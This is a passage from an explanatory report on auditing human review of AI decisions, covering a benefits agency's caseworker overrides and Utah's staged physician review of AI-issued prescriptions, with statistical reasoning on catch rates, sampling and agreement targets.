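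Seeding 200 errors instead of 50 would barely narrow that range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the second readings. The agency could learn more from those readings by concentrating them on overrides, since accepting a suggestion leaves the AI's result unchanged. In the sample, caseworkers also overrode 12 of the 20 wrong suggestions, so 12 of their 31 overrides were right (39%). If the agency checked 400 overrides and found the same share, the interval would run from about 34% to 44%, well below the 50% needed for overrides to correct as many results as they spoil. The agency should mix in some accepted cases so that the second readers cannot guess which decisions were overrides.

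The agency would still need the seeded errors, because their catch rate indicates how well the caseworkers would protect people if the AI suddenly became worse. The 20 real errors in the sample provide a rough check on the seeded ones. Caseworkers caught 60% of the real errors too. If they had caught only a few, it would have meant that the seeded errors were probably too easy to catch.

The second readers can also be wrong. If they misjudge 2% of the 400 cases, that is eight errors, which is a lot compared with 19 wrongful overrides. Having two people reread each case, with a third to settle disagreements, would reduce this problem. The problem is worse for predictions such as reoffending, where a second reading is only another opinion.

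### Staged review in Utah

An organisation can also begin with full review and relax it as evidence accumulates. Utah is testing this with Nolla Health's AI system, which issues first prescriptions for acne. The pilot covers adults and treatments applied to the skin, and excludes severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). It ends in October 2027.

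Lund (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, describes the three stages that the company has announced:

| Stage | Review | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | Two physicians independently approve every prescription in advance | Common errors, before they reach a patient | Rare errors, and any that both physicians accept |
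| Up to 500 patients | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Less common errors and early side effects | Nothing is stopped in advance, so some harm may come first |
| Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | A sudden rise in errors | Rare errors outside the sample that no patient reports |

ASCO AI in Oncology describes daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

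The early stages include too few patients to rule out rare serious adverse events. If none of 100 patients has one, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. If none of 500 does, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. In the third stage, suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a month and physicians check 100 of them. If one prescription in 200 contains a certain error, the sample has only a 39% chance of including one. An error in 5% of prescriptions would almost certainly appear in the sample.

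A more serious weakness of the agreement target is that a physician who approved every prescription without looking would produce 100% agreement, so inattentive review would help the AI pass. The company reports that clinicians have already agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations, but that figure has the same weakness if they saw the recommendations first. The state could ask physicians to choose a treatment before they see the AI's choice. Alternatively, it could insert some deliberately wrong prescriptions in the first stage, where software could block any that a physician approved.

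The state's contract with the company, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), adds some protection beyond the reviewers. It prevents the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and it provides for outside auditors, whom the state vets.

In an earlier Utah pilot, AI from a company called Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to suspend the pilot. The officials refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). Green warns about this kind of reassurance. Physician review is a good reason to continue only if the physicians catch the AI's errors, and agreement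 rates alone cannot show whether they do.

ICT&Health's *AI autonomously prescribes drugs. Is it safe?* reports early results in which the physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's renewals, rising to 97% after a second physician's review. The second review therefore favored the AI in about two-thirds of the disagreements, which suggests that the first physicians' objections were often doubtful. But the state describes further review only for disagreements. If nobody reviewed the approvals again, the second review could only raise the agreement rate, and wrong renewals that the first physician accepted would have stayed hidden. Reviewing some approvals a second time would correct this.

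Fortune (2026) reported that in the Doctronic pilot, a doctor must review the first 250 renewals in each category of medication before the AI can process renewals in that category independently. Separate thresholds are sensible because good results with one type of drug are weak evidence of good results with another.

Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) objects that staged designs make human review "episodic rather than continuous". Reviewers who check only a sample of cases can't stop every error before it reaches a patient. But for a low-risk treatment, carefully reviewing 10% of cases may reveal more about the system than hurriedly signing off on all of them. The case for continuous review is stronger where a single error could kill a patient.

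### Acting on the results

An organisation should decide before the audit which results would make it change its approach, because afterwards it may be tempted to excuse a system it has already paid for. The benefits agency in the example has four main options.

It could keep the reviewers as they are. Their overrides introduce more errors than they correct, but they are still worthwhile if the corrected errors would have done, on average, more than about 1.6 times the harm of the introduced ones (47.5 ÷ 30). That might be true if most of the corrected errors would have left families without money and most of the introduced ones led to small overpayments.

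If the harms are about equal, the agency could, for example, require a second opinion before an override takes effect. If that stopped half of the wrong overrides and a tenth of the right ones, review would correct 27 errors in 1,000 cases and overturn about 24 correct suggestions, a small net gain. The agency would have to repeat the audit to find out whether the second opinions worked that well.

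The seeds may also show that the agency should restrict the system. Suppose the caseworkers caught 25 of 30 wrong suggestions to stop a benefit, but only 5 of 20 wrong suggestions that a claimant was entitled to nothing more. The agency could keep using the AI for decisions about stopping benefits and have caseworkers assess further entitlements without it.

Whether the agency should withdraw the AI depends on how well caseworkers decide without it. With the AI and human review, about 93% of decisions are right. If caseworkers alone get 96% right in a similar sample, the agency should withdraw the AI unless the time it saves justifies the extra errors. If they get 85% right, withdrawing it would make decisions worse, so the agency should improve the review instead. The AI alone would get 95% right, which is better than with review, but the law may forbid letting it decide alone, and nobody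 would be checking individual cases if it failed.
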